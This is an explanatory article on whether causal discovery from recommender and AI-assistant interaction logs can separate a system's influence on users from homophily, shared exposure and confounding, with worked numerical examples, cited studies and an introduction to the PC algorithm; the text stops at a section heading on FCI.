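# Can causal discovery from interaction logs separate an AI system's influence on users from homophily and confounding?

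## The question, the data and the basics of causal graphs

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts each user sees, and AI assistants write replies to what users type. Both leave an interaction log, a time-stamped record of what the system showed or said to users and what they did. Causal discovery is a family of methods for learning causes from data such as these logs. The methods produce a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means a direct causal effect, or a set of graphs if several fit the data equally well. Whether these methods can isolate a system's effect on its users depends on what the log contains and what the analyst is willing to assume.

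In such logs, people who see more of something typically seek more of it later. Suppose a video app shows some users many cooking clips in March, and in April those users search for cooking more than others do. One explanation is influence, which is the difference an exposure makes to behaviour compared with a stated alternative. An exposure is whatever the system showed or said to a user. Another explanation is that these users already liked cooking. The app groups people with similar histories and serves them similar clips, so the clips went to people who would have searched anyway. This is an example of homophily, sociologists' term for the tendency of similar people to be connected or grouped. Homophily makes people's behaviour match without one affecting another. In a social network, observation alone cannot in general separate it from contagion, in which one person's behaviour does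 affect another's. The cause may also lie outside the app. A televised baking contest could fill its viewers' feeds with cooking clips and also lead them to search for recipes. This is shared exposure, in which a common event or common content reaches several users and makes their behaviour move together.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives an Amazon example of each alternative explanation to influence. In the first, a shopper who came for winter gloves clicks on a recommended winter hat, but someone buying gloves in the cold may well have searched for a hat next anyway. In the second, the writer George Saunders went on television in January 2013 to promote a new book, and many people visited its page and clicked through to the older books listed beside it. The broadcast may have made them curious about all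 his books, in which case some would have found the older ones without the links.

The difference matters when someone blames a system for harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from the age of nine. According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, her lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta replied that she had struggled for reasons apart from social media, including a turbulent home life. CBS News adds that the companies also cited her family history, learning disabilities and difficulties at school. Meta has since appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). An unhappy home can lead a child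 to spend more time on her phone and also make her ill. If that fully explained her illness, a better-designed feed would not have helped her, yet a record of her hours online and her later distress could look the same as if the feed had caused it.

### What the logs record and omit

A full recommender log has a row for every item shown on every page. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) used five months of such records for 86,192 users. Its browse log recorded the time, the page view, the user, each recommended item, its position in the list and whether the user clicked. Separate logs recorded clicks and purchases across the whole site, including items that users had found by searching. These logs are useful here because demand that arises independently of the recommender often appears as a search.

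Many public data sets contain much less. *LoopMemGR* (2026), a paper on generative recommendation, points out that Amazon-style data list only the items users interacted with. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell what else was on the page. To fill this gap, *LoopMemGR* trains a simulated recommender, replays each user's history through it, and marks an item as skipped if the user's next interaction was with something else. The resulting data may be useful for training a recommender, but they are not evidence of influence, because the exposures come from the simulator rather than the system being studied.

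Real exposure rows can record items that the user never saw. The news logs in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) have one row for each recommended article, with the user, the date and the article's rank. Each row shows that the article was on the reader's list that day, but the reader may never have scrolled down to it.

Some logs also record how a user reached an item. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of 4.79 billion interactions by a million users of the streaming service Yandex.Music. A flag on each event shows whether the user found the track themselves or reached it through a recommendation. The flag marks 48.74 percent of listens as coming from recommendations. Listeners might have played some of those tracks anyway, so this figure doesn't measure the influence of recommendations.

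Almost no log records which other item the system could have shown in the same place, or how likely it was to show it. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms store a second candidate beside each item shown, together with the relative probability of the two. A more modest addition is an exploration flag, which records random variation that the system added to its choice of what to show. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a log of this kind from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, each time the app drew up a list of videos, it had a fixed probability of replacing one with a video picked at random from a pool of 7,583. This produced 1,186,059 random exposures among 27,285 users, roughly one for every 270 ordinary recommendations in the data. Kuaishou kept the probability secret for commercial reasons.

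An assistant log is mostly text. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT models to users who consented to have their transcripts published. Each conversation comes with timestamps, the user's country and state, browser details and a scrambled ("hashed") form of the internet address. Users had no accounts, so a researcher following one person over time has to guess from addresses and browser details which conversations belong together. The log also covers only the chat itself, so it may not show whether a user took the assistant's advice about a job or a medicine.

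The lack of reliable identities is a serious gap, because without them an analyst can't tell whether individual users changed or the mix of users did. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied six months of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identify people by account logins and cookies. The share of simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of tasks, while the share of more complex information gathering rose from 12.7 to 19.2 percent. But the habits of the roughly 12,000 individuals they followed hardly changed. The changes in the population were about three times as large as those within users, and came mainly from newcomers who differed from earlier adopters. An analyst with only the daily totals could easily have mistaken this change in who used Copilot for Copilot's effect on its users.

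### Three effects that go by the name of influence

Defining influence requires stating an alternative, and different alternatives give different effects. The narrowest effect is that of one exposure, which is the difference between what a user does after seeing a clip and what the same user would have done after seeing whatever else would have filled the slot. For an assistant, the exposure might be a single reply or a whole conversation, which is harder to define.

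A second effect is that of the policy, the rule the system uses to decide what to show. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) defines this effect as the result of replacing one recommendation policy with another for the entire population and letting the system settle again. An ordinary A/B test can miss it because only a small share of users get the new policy, which therefore runs in an environment still shaped mostly by the old one.

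The effect of a policy is more than the sum of its exposures, because the system learns from users' responses. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a recommender that underestimates how much a user likes a category. It rarely shows the category, so it gets little data to correct its estimate. A temporary campaign that puts the category in the feed can break this loop. The user responds, the system revises its estimate, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. A log would then show a few exposures followed by a lasting rise in viewing, although the user's taste had not changed.

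The broadest comparison is with a world without the system. About 30 percent of the Amazon page views that Sharma and colleagues examined came through recommendation links. But for the products on which they could estimate the effect, at least 75 percent of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommender. They also cite a month-long experiment on a Latin American shopping site that randomly gave recommendations to some of 600,000 users and withheld them from the rest. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 percent.

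Even asking about outcomes "with the algorithm or without it" can be too vague, because the answer can depend on which feed users started with. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm moved an overall index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Among those already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. Removing a system from its current users can therefore have no effect even if introducing it did, so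 anyone who reports "the effect of the algorithm" has to say where the users started. The Los Angeles jurors had instructions to disregard the content of what the plaintiff saw. They were judging features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, which is closer to a question about the policy than about any one exposure.

*Causal Structure Learning with Recommendation System* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how the trouble arises within a single purchase. A customer on a shopping site already has a next item in mind, perhaps because it goes with something just bought. The site sends the customer's history to the recommender, which returns a list. If the intended item is on the list, the customer clicks on it. If it isn't, the customer may change their mind and click on another recommendation, or ignore the list and search for the intended item.

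Suppose one customer clicks on a recommended item because the recommendation changed their mind, and another clicks because the item they already wanted was on the list. The recommendation influenced only the first customer, but the log records the same click for both. Xu and colleagues stress that feedback data of this kind do not reveal which of the two happened. If anything, the example understates the difficulty, because it takes the customer's intention as given, when last week's recommendations may have created it.

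An experiment can still estimate how many purchases a recommendation adds on net, without identifying the customers it influenced. Suppose a site withholds a kettle recommendation at random, and 12 in 100 customers buy the kettle when they get the recommendation, compared with 9 in 100 when they don't. The recommendation then accounts for a net 3 purchases per 100 customers, though nobody can tell which customers made them because of it. Most methods for logs try to estimate averages like this one.

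### Chains, forks and colliders

We can draw such stories as causal graphs and work out which correlations each would produce. Most of this reasoning relies on three small patterns.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third, as in exposure → watching → searching. For example, a user sees a cooking clip, watches it and then searches for more. Exposure and searching are correlated, but if watching is the only route between them, the correlation vanishes among users who watched the same amount. An analyst who controls for watch time therefore removes the effect they set out to measure.

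A fork has a common cause in the middle: exposure ← taste → searching. The ranker shows cooking clips to people who like cooking, and those people also search for recipes. Here too, exposure and searching are correlated, and the correlation vanishes once the analyst compares users with the same taste. But this time the comparison is right, because the clips didn't cause the correlation.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, so an arrow points into it from each. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a click, which depends on both the user's preference and the item's popularity. Suppose half of all users have a strong taste for a given item, half of all items are popular, the two are unrelated, and a user clicks exactly when at least one of them holds. Every click on an unpopular item then comes from a user with a strong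 taste for it, compared with only half of the clicks on popular items. Taste and popularity are therefore strongly related among the clicks, even though they are unrelated in the population. Selecting or adjusting on a collider creates this kind of correlation, and a data set that contains only items people interacted with is already selected on one.

An analyst cannot tell from correlations alone which pattern is present. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built four small data sets that show this. In all four, a regression of outcome on exposure has a slope of 1, and a third measured factor has a correlation of 0.7 with exposure. Where that factor is a confounder, adjusting for it lowers the slope to 0.5, the true effect. Where it is a collider, adjusting gives 0.55, but the true effect is 1. Where it is the middle of a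 chain, adjusting gives 0, but the total effect is 1. An analyst can avoid the collider and chain errors by adjusting only for a measurement of the factor taken before the exposure. This does not work for the fourth data set, where two unmeasured causes both affect the factor and adjusting gives 0.88 instead of 1.

### From a graph to an effect

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding some or all of what normally determines it. A hard intervention overrides all of it, which in the graph means deleting every arrow into the variable. Xu and colleagues give the example of recommending televisions to every customer, whatever their history. A soft intervention only shifts the variable's probabilities, and they regard a recommender's effect on shoppers as usually soft. The notation do(x) distinguishes intervening from observing. P(y | x) is how often behaviour y occurs among users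 who happened to get exposure x, while P(y | do(x)) is how often it would occur if the system gave x to everyone.

The two differ when there is a confounder, a common cause of exposure and behaviour, which is latent if the log does not record it. Past consumption is the standard case. As *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) describes, what people consumed before affects both what the platform does next and what they consume next. If the log records a set of variables W that blocks every path entering exposure by an arrow (a "back-door" path), and if exposure affects none of them, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

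P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) P(w)

The formula takes the rate of the behaviour among users of each kind w who got exposure x, then averages those rates, weighting each by that kind's share of the whole population. The raw rate P(y | x) is wrong because it weights by each kind's share of the exposed users instead.

Suppose half of an app's users are football fans, and the app shows a football clip to 80 percent of the fans and 20 percent of the others. Later, 60 percent of fans and 10 percent of the others search for football, whether or not they saw the clip, so the clip has no effect. Among users who saw the clip, 80 percent are fans, so the search rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50 percent. Among users who did not see it, 20 percent are fans, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20 percent. The clip therefore appears to raise the search rate by 30 percentage points. Weighting fans and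 others equally, to match their shares of all users, makes both rates 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35 percent and brings the estimated effect to zero.

The calculation requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that users of every relevant kind had some chance of each exposure. If the app showed the clip to all fans and to nobody else, the log would contain no fans who weren't shown the clip, so the rate the formula needs for them would be missing. Recommenders come close to this by design. *Causal Inference out of Control* notes that their actions correlate strongly with the user data they take in and are sometimes a fixed function of that data.

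An effect is identified if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In the football case, a log that records who is a fan identifies the effect, which is zero. In the shopping example, 1,000 clicks on recommended items could come from 1,000 swayed customers or from none, so the clicks alone do not identify the number swayed. A larger log would not help, because even with ten million clicks the answer could be anywhere from none to all.

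### What discovery methods have to assume

The adjustment formula requires a known graph. Causal discovery tries to infer the graph from data, and many of its methods do this by testing which variables are independent of which others. These tests can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences, which are called Markov equivalent. Suppose a log gives weekly totals of exposures, saved items and searches. In one possible graph, a chain, exposures lead people to save items, and saved items lead to searches. In another, a fork, the ranker uses saved items to decide what to show, and saved items also prompt searches. Both graphs make exposures and searches correlated overall but independent given saves, even though the system affects searches only in the chain. The tests could detect a collider, in which exposures and searches both affect saves, because it is the only one of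 the three structures that leaves exposures and searches independent until the analyst conditions on saves.

One of the two assumptions that connect the tests to a graph is causal sufficiency, which means that every common cause of the measured variables is itself measured. This is a strong assumption for an interaction log. If a log records only exposure and behaviour, assuming sufficiency rules out taste and outside events as common causes, which is what the data were supposed to test. Any correlation must then come from an arrow between exposure and behaviour.

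Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure and not from effects that cancel. Effects can easily cancel on a platform that targets the people who need its help. For example, a music service might offer a discount only to customers at risk of leaving. The discount raises their renewal rate from 40 to 60 percent, and loyal customers, who get no discount, also renew at 60 percent. Discount and renewal are then uncorrelated in the log, so a method that relies on faithfulness will leave out the arrow from discount to renewal, even though the discount has an effect. The effects don't have to cancel exactly, because with limited data a test cannot distinguish a very small correlation from none.

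### Two worlds with the same log

As a numerical example, let U be a user's taste for some kind of content. Let Z be the exploration flag, which here is a number, the random amount by which the system raised or lowered what it would otherwise have shown. U and Z are independent, and each has variance 1. Exposure is their sum, X = U + Z, so the system shows people what they like, plus some noise. Y is later behaviour, such as how much of that content the user seeks out.

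In the similarity world, behaviour depends on taste and not on exposure, so Y = U + noise, where the noise is independent of everything else and has variance 1. In the influence world, taste affects behaviour only through what the system shows, so Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise has variance 1.5.

Exposure, X, has variance 1 + 1 = 2 in both worlds. In the similarity world, the variance of Y is 1 + 1 = 2. X and Y share only the term U, so their covariance is the variance of U, 1. In the influence world, the variance of Y is 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The slope of a regression of Y on X is the covariance divided by the variance of X.

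| | Similarity world | Influence world |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of Y | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of X and Y | 1 | 1 |
| Regression slope | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True effect of one more unit of X | 0 | 0.5 |

If the system raised everyone's exposure by one unit, behaviour would rise by half a unit in the influence world and would not change in the similarity world, but the regression gives 0.5 in both. If the variables follow normal distributions, X and Y have the same joint distribution in the two worlds, so no method can tell the worlds apart from X and Y alone. U could also be something other than taste. If each row of the log is a day instead of a user, and U is the size of that day's news, the similarity world becomes a case of shared exposure with the same numbers.

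Mixtures of the two worlds also fit. Suppose Y = bX + cU + noise, so that exposure and taste both matter. The covariance of X and Y is then 2b + c, which equals 1 when c = 1 − 2b. For the variance of Y to be 2, the noise must have variance 1 + 2b − 2b², which is possible when b lies between about −0.37 and 1.37. A log of X and Y is therefore consistent with a system that strongly promotes the behaviour, has no effect on it, or mildly discourages it. We could tell the two original worlds apart if the log also held U or the exploration flag Z.

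## Why user similarity and shared exposure look like influence

In the similarity world, a hidden variable, taste, made exposure look effective when it had no effect. Taste also makes users resemble one another, and recommenders rely on this resemblance. Sociologists faced an earlier version of this problem when they studied whether friends pass habits on to each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observing friends cannot in general determine whether they do, however many friends one observes.

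Their example is the parental question of whether a boy called Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, or because Joey gave him a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The two may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met at a thrill-seekers' club with a public membership list. They may have met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from an unrecorded taste for thrills that also makes them jump. Or they may both jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940.

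The inspiration and the parasite are forms of contagion, so restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge. The shared interests are homophily and the collapsing bridge is shared exposure, and in those cases restraining Joey would not affect whether Ian jumps.

### How selecting friends creates a correlation

Shalizi and Thomas assume that people have lasting traits that the data omit, and that these traits affect both who befriends whom and how people behave. A person's earlier behaviour may affect their later behaviour. Another person's earlier behaviour may affect it too, but only if the two are friends, and this is the contagion that researchers want to measure. The premises allow contagion without requiring it. But they also create a second connection between Joey's behaviour and Ian's:

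Joey's earlier jump ← Joey's taste → friendship ← Ian's taste → Ian's later jump

Friendship is a collider on this path because both boys' tastes affect it. The path produces no correlation among people paired at random, but restricting a study to pairs of friends makes their tastes correlated within the sample. Joey's earlier jump is then evidence about his own taste and therefore about Ian's, so it can predict what Ian does next even if neither boy affects the other.

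Suppose the bridge is low and people jump off it for fun in the summer. Half of all people love thrills and jump in 50 percent of weeks, while the rest jump in 10 percent. Nobody copies anybody, and 80 percent of friendships join two people of the same type. If Joey jumped last week, the chance that he loves thrills is 0.25 / 0.30, or 83 percent. The chance that his friend Ian loves thrills is then 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2, or 70 percent, and the chance that Ian jumps this week is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38 percent. If Joey did not jump, the same steps give a 26.6 percent chance that Ian jumps this week.

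| Chance that Ian jumps this week | Joey jumped last week | Joey did not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian and Joey are friends | 38.0% | 26.6% | 11.4 points |
| Friends, and Ian did not jump last week | 32.6% | 21.3% | 11.3 points |
| Friends, and Ian jumped last week | 46.8% | 41.2% | 5.7 points |
| Friends, and Ian loves thrills | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Strangers paired at random | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

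The 11.4-point gap looks like the effect of Joey's example, and the true effect is zero.

### Remedies that fail

Comparing people whose own past behaviour was the same, as in the second and third rows of the table, still leaves a gap because a single week's behaviour is a poor measure of taste. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) gives a more realistic example from an imaginary college. Pat and Lee become friends because injuries have forced both to give up competitive running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does too, months later. Their weights at the start of the year cannot explain this pattern, because the injuries affect how their weights change afterwards.

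Adding a third person who is friends with Ian or Joey doesn't help either, because the path through the two tastes is still there. Assuming that all the relationships are linear also doesn't help, because the two worlds with the same log were both linear.

A cleverer remedy uses one-way friendships. Suppose Ian names Joey as a friend, but Joey doesn't name Ian. Influence should then run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's behavior should predict Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. Similarity is mutual, so it should help prediction equally in both directions. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in a 2007 study that reported that obesity spreads between friends.

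The flaw is that a person's closest match among their friends may be more similar to someone else. In Ogburn's example, Lee may be the only injured runner Pat knows, but Lee has met someone with exactly the same injury at a support group, so Pat is not Lee's closest match.

Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on simulated networks of 400 people. Each person had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and people with similar traits were more likely to know each other. Each person then named one acquaintance as a friend, with some preference for people near the middle of the range. Each person's initial behaviour was a curved function of their own trait, and it then rose faster for people with higher trait values. Nobody influenced anybody else. Shalizi and Thomas regressed each person's final behaviour on that person's earlier behaviour, the earlier behaviour of the friend they had named, and the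 earlier behaviour of anyone who had named them.

If the argument from asymmetry were sound, the difference between the two directions would have been positive in about half of the 5,000 simulation runs, but it was positive in about 77 percent. Most of the estimates for the named friend (4,010) were negative, which isn't what the spread of a habit would look like, but the argument relies only on the difference. The simulation shows that asymmetry can arise without contagion, but it doesn't show that it usually does. Shalizi and Thomas suggest working out how much asymmetry similarity alone could produce, so that a larger asymmetry would still count as evidence of contagion. They also propose, more broadly, putting bounds on contagion when its exact size can't be determined. Researchers still pursue this approach, and *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent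 Homophily* (2026) starts from the same confounding.

Influence can also look like a difference in taste between groups. In another of their simulations, people belonged to two types and mostly had friends of their own type. Everyone started with a choice made by coin flip, and at each step one person nearly always copied a randomly chosen friend. After 3,000 steps, choice had become associated with type, although type had no effect on choice. The association changed direction during the run. If one group of users prefers a certain kind of video, that preference may therefore be the result of earlier copying.

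### Two ways out

The false signal disappears if the hidden trait affects behaviour only through measured variables. Suppose people need a permit to jump, and a love of thrills affects jumping only by leading people to buy one. Comparing permit holders only with each other, and everyone else only with each other, then blocks the path from love of thrills to jumping.

Alternatively, measured variables can carry all of the trait's effect on the tie. If thrill-lovers become friends only by joining the club, and the membership list is public, we learn nothing more about two members' tastes from their friendship. Either condition is enough, but it must hold completely. If some thrill-lovers also meet in the queue for a roller coaster, part of the false signal returns. According to Shalizi and Thomas, deciding whether a study meets either condition takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistical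 technique.

They also describe a test that does not select on friendship. It splits the network into random halves, checks whether past behaviour in one half helps predict future behaviour in the other, and repeats this over many splits. They present it more as a possibility than as a working method, since it may have very little power to detect real contagion. It also fails if one person's hidden traits directly affect another's behaviour.

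### From friends to similar users

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which chooses items for a user from the behaviour of similar users. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, compare its simplest form with a recommender based on friends. Both base recommendations on what a pool of other people consumed. Users choose the pool when it consists of their friends, while in collaborative filtering the algorithm chooses it by comparing past behaviour, so similarity replaces friendship as the link between users.

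Suppose two people on a video app both watch a lot of clips about baking bread. One then watches a clip about sharpening knives. The system shows the same clip to the other, who later searches for knives. The first user's behaviour precedes and predicts the second's, as Joey's preceded and predicted Ian's. But the second user may be a keen cook who would have searched for knives without seeing the clip. An analyst who studies pairs of users that the system treats as similar selects on similarity, just as a study of friends selects on friendship.

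If the log records exposures, the analyst can compare each user's exposure with that user's later behaviour instead of analysing pairs of users. The bias then comes from a fork, as with the cooking clips, because taste affects both exposure and later behaviour. In this case, however, taste affects exposure through past behaviour, which determines which users the system treats as similar.

The analogy with friendship is limited because nobody can list everything that makes two people friends, whereas a ranking rule is a program, and a platform can in principle record all of its inputs. Taste would affect exposure only through those inputs, so recording them would meet the condition about the tie. Chaney and colleagues urge platforms at least to log details of the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour.

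Real logs may not come close to this. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, point out that common engineering practices, such as building a recommender from separate modules, lead a system to ignore features that the platform has observed, which has much the same result as never having observed them. Even a complete record would not guarantee overlap.

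*Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (Sharma and Cosley, 2016) estimates how much similarity inflates apparent influence in feeds that list friends' recent activity. Sharma and Cosley matched each of a user's friends with a stranger who was about as active and whose past choices overlapped with the user's to the same degree. They then counted how often the user's actions matched recent actions by the friends and by the strangers. Because the strangers' actions never appeared in the user's feed, Sharma and Cosley attributed only the excess matches with friends to copying.

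On the music site Last.fm, 1.5 percent of the songs that users marked as "loved" were among the ten that their friends had loved most recently. Subtracting the overlap with strangers who had similar tastes left 0.3 percent as the estimate of copying. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 percent of actions across Last.fm, the book site Goodreads, the film site Flixster and the photo site Flickr. Similarity accounted for more than 85 percent of the overlap between friends on Flixster but less than 15 percent on Flickr, so no single discount would correct the raw figures for every site. The method also overestimated copying in a test on partly simulated data, where it gave 2 percent when the true figure was 1 percent.

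This design would be harder to use on a collaborative filter. Similar strangers make a good comparison group only if their behaviour doesn't affect the user, but a collaborative filter bases the user's recommendations on what similar strangers do. Sharma and Cosley acknowledge that recommendations could create this kind of indirect influence, which their estimates leave out.

### Shared events and shared groups

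Homophily exists before the behaviour and would lead friends to act alike on any bridge. Shared exposure, such as a collapsing bridge, makes people jump whether or not they have anything in common. The two are often harder to tell apart in real cases. In another of Ogburn's examples, two students, Cam and Sam, move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam starts eating there at once and gains weight, while Sam takes a bus to a distant grocery store for several months before switching to fast food. The delay makes it look as if Sam picked up the habit from Cam. If the two became friends because they were neighbours, the case involves both homophily and shared exposure.

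Sharma and Cosley's matching also does not control for shared exposure. Two friends who go to the same concert may both love the band's songs the next day, while a stranger with identical taste who stayed at home does not.

In a recommender log, comparing each user with themselves on other days removes the effect of stable taste, and comparing users on the same day removes the effect of a news event that affected everyone equally. But much news reaches mainly the people who already care about it. Suppose a football club signs a famous player. Each fan of the club usually sees two football clips and makes one football search a day, but on the day of the signing sees six clips and makes three searches. Other users see no football clips and make no football searches on either day. After an analyst subtracts the fans' usual behaviour and the change among other users, each fan still has four extra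 clips and two extra searches. Each extra clip seems to cause half a search, though the news may have caused both extra searches.

Economists call a related difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both. Similarly, members of a group may behave alike because the group's behaviour affects each member, or because they have similar characteristics and surroundings.

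The problem remains even if the data include every relevant characteristic. In the linear model in Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), a person's expected behaviour is β times the group's average behaviour plus γ times a personal characteristic z. If everyone in a group has the same z, the group's average is γz / (1 − β). This average is 2z if β = 0 and γ = 2, where the group has no influence, and also if β = 0.5 and γ = 1, where half of it comes from the group. Manski also showed that a researcher who doesn't already know which groups people respond to cannot learn this from their behaviour. Outsiders studying a recommender are often in that position, because the system groups users by a rule that its operator rarely publishes.

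### When a system learns from its own effects

A recommender regularly recalculates which users are similar, using behaviour that its own recommendations helped to produce. Recommendations affect clicks, the clicks become training data, and the retrained system makes the next recommendations. Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding. If the model doesn't account for the effect of recommendations on clicks, some of that effect will be wrongly attributed to users' preferences.

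They simulated this feedback loop with 100 users. How much each user would enjoy each item was fixed, and users could judge most of that enjoyment in advance. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user picked one item based on its expected enjoyment and its place in the recommended list. Four recommenders ranked items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's contacts had consumed, or by matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering that infers hidden dimensions of taste. For comparison, a fifth ranked items at random and an "ideal" one ranked them by exactly how much each user would enjoy them. In one version, the recommenders trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90.

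Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender. They measured homogeneity as the overlap between the items the two had consumed, compared with the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders were trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one raised homogeneity above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items less than they would have under the ideal recommender tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

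Users' tastes could not change in this simulation, so only their behaviour converged. Someone who saw only the log might mistake this for homophily or conclude that their tastes had converged. The loop also complicates adjustment for past behaviour, which confounds the effect of the next exposure but is partly a result of earlier ones. Adjusting for last month's viewing makes sense when estimating the effect of one more clip, but it removes part of the effect when estimating what the policy has done since January.

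Later work supports the result but shows how much it depends on the measure. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description, ran 400 trials of each recommender, and also found much stronger homogenization with repeated training. A companion paper, *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), changed one line of code among hundreds to pair users by their true preferences instead of the recommender's estimates. Matrix factorization and the attribute-based recommender then made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

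Both measures are reasonable, as Winecoff and colleagues say, but pairing users by their true preferences seems better for separating influence from similarity. The recommender estimates preferences from the same behaviour that the overlap measures, and it gives similar lists to users it considers alike, so pairing those users is another case of selecting on the tie. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and again found that every other recommender except the random one produced more homogeneity than the ideal recommender.

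The newest test, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), ran two-year simulations with monthly retraining, starting from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. It varied the share of choices that users took from the recommendations, from none to all. On the Amazon data, going from none to all more than doubled the overlap between users for three of the eight recommenders. On the Last.fm data, the largest increase was about 15 percent, and one recommender slightly reduced the overlap.

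Their results on the variety of each person's own consumption seem to conflict. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, clearly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. But variety fell from month to month at every level of reliance, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain is illusory. However, the comparison between levels of reliance is the relevant one for measuring influence, because it holds the simulated world fixed and changes only the use of recommendations. The monthly decline probably owes much to how the simulated users choose on their own, since 80 percent of the options they consider are items that are already popular or that they have consumed before. A log that followed the same users over time would show their consumption narrowing, which could easily be attributed to the recommender.

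## Constraint-based discovery: inferring causes from independence tests

A log that records only exposure and behaviour is the same in the similarity world and the influence world. Once the log includes the exploration flag Z, the two worlds differ in which variables are independent. Constraint-based methods use such differences by running a series of independence tests and keeping only the graphs that would produce the results.

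### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced the PC algorithm, named after their first initials, in 1991. It assumes causal sufficiency, faithfulness and a graph without loops. Suppose a video app's log records four things about each user: how many cooking clips they watched last month, the exploration flag, how many cooking clips the app showed them this month, and how often they searched for recipes the month after. The analyst has this data but doesn't know the true graph, in which past viewing and the flag both affect exposure, and only exposure affects searches.

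PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables, six in all. It first tests each pair without conditioning on anything. The flag is random, so it is independent of past viewing, and PC removes the edge between them. PC then tests the remaining pairs among users who have the same value of a third variable. Among users with the same exposure, searches are independent of both past viewing and the flag, so PC removes those two edges. The three edges left connect exposure to each of the other variables. In a larger log, PC would then condition on two variables at once, then three, and so on.

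PC then adds arrowheads. Past viewing and the flag each have an edge to exposure but none to each other, and they are independent without conditioning on exposure. Only a collider fits this pattern, so PC points both edges into exposure. If the edge between exposure and searches also pointed into exposure, past viewing and searches would be independent overall, which they aren't. PC therefore points that edge from exposure to searches, finding the effect of the recommendations without any information about the order of events. The worked example in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* has the same pattern of independences.

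In the original PC algorithm, removing an edge changes which tests come next, so the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tests pairs. *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* describes a variant, PC-stable, that avoids this by removing edges only at the end of each round.

A hidden common cause is a more serious problem. In the similarity world, where a latent taste drives both exposure X and behaviour Y, Z and Y are independent until the analyst conditions on X. PC cannot represent the latent taste, so it returns Z → X ← Y, a graph in which later searches cause earlier recommendations.

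### FCI and its edge marks

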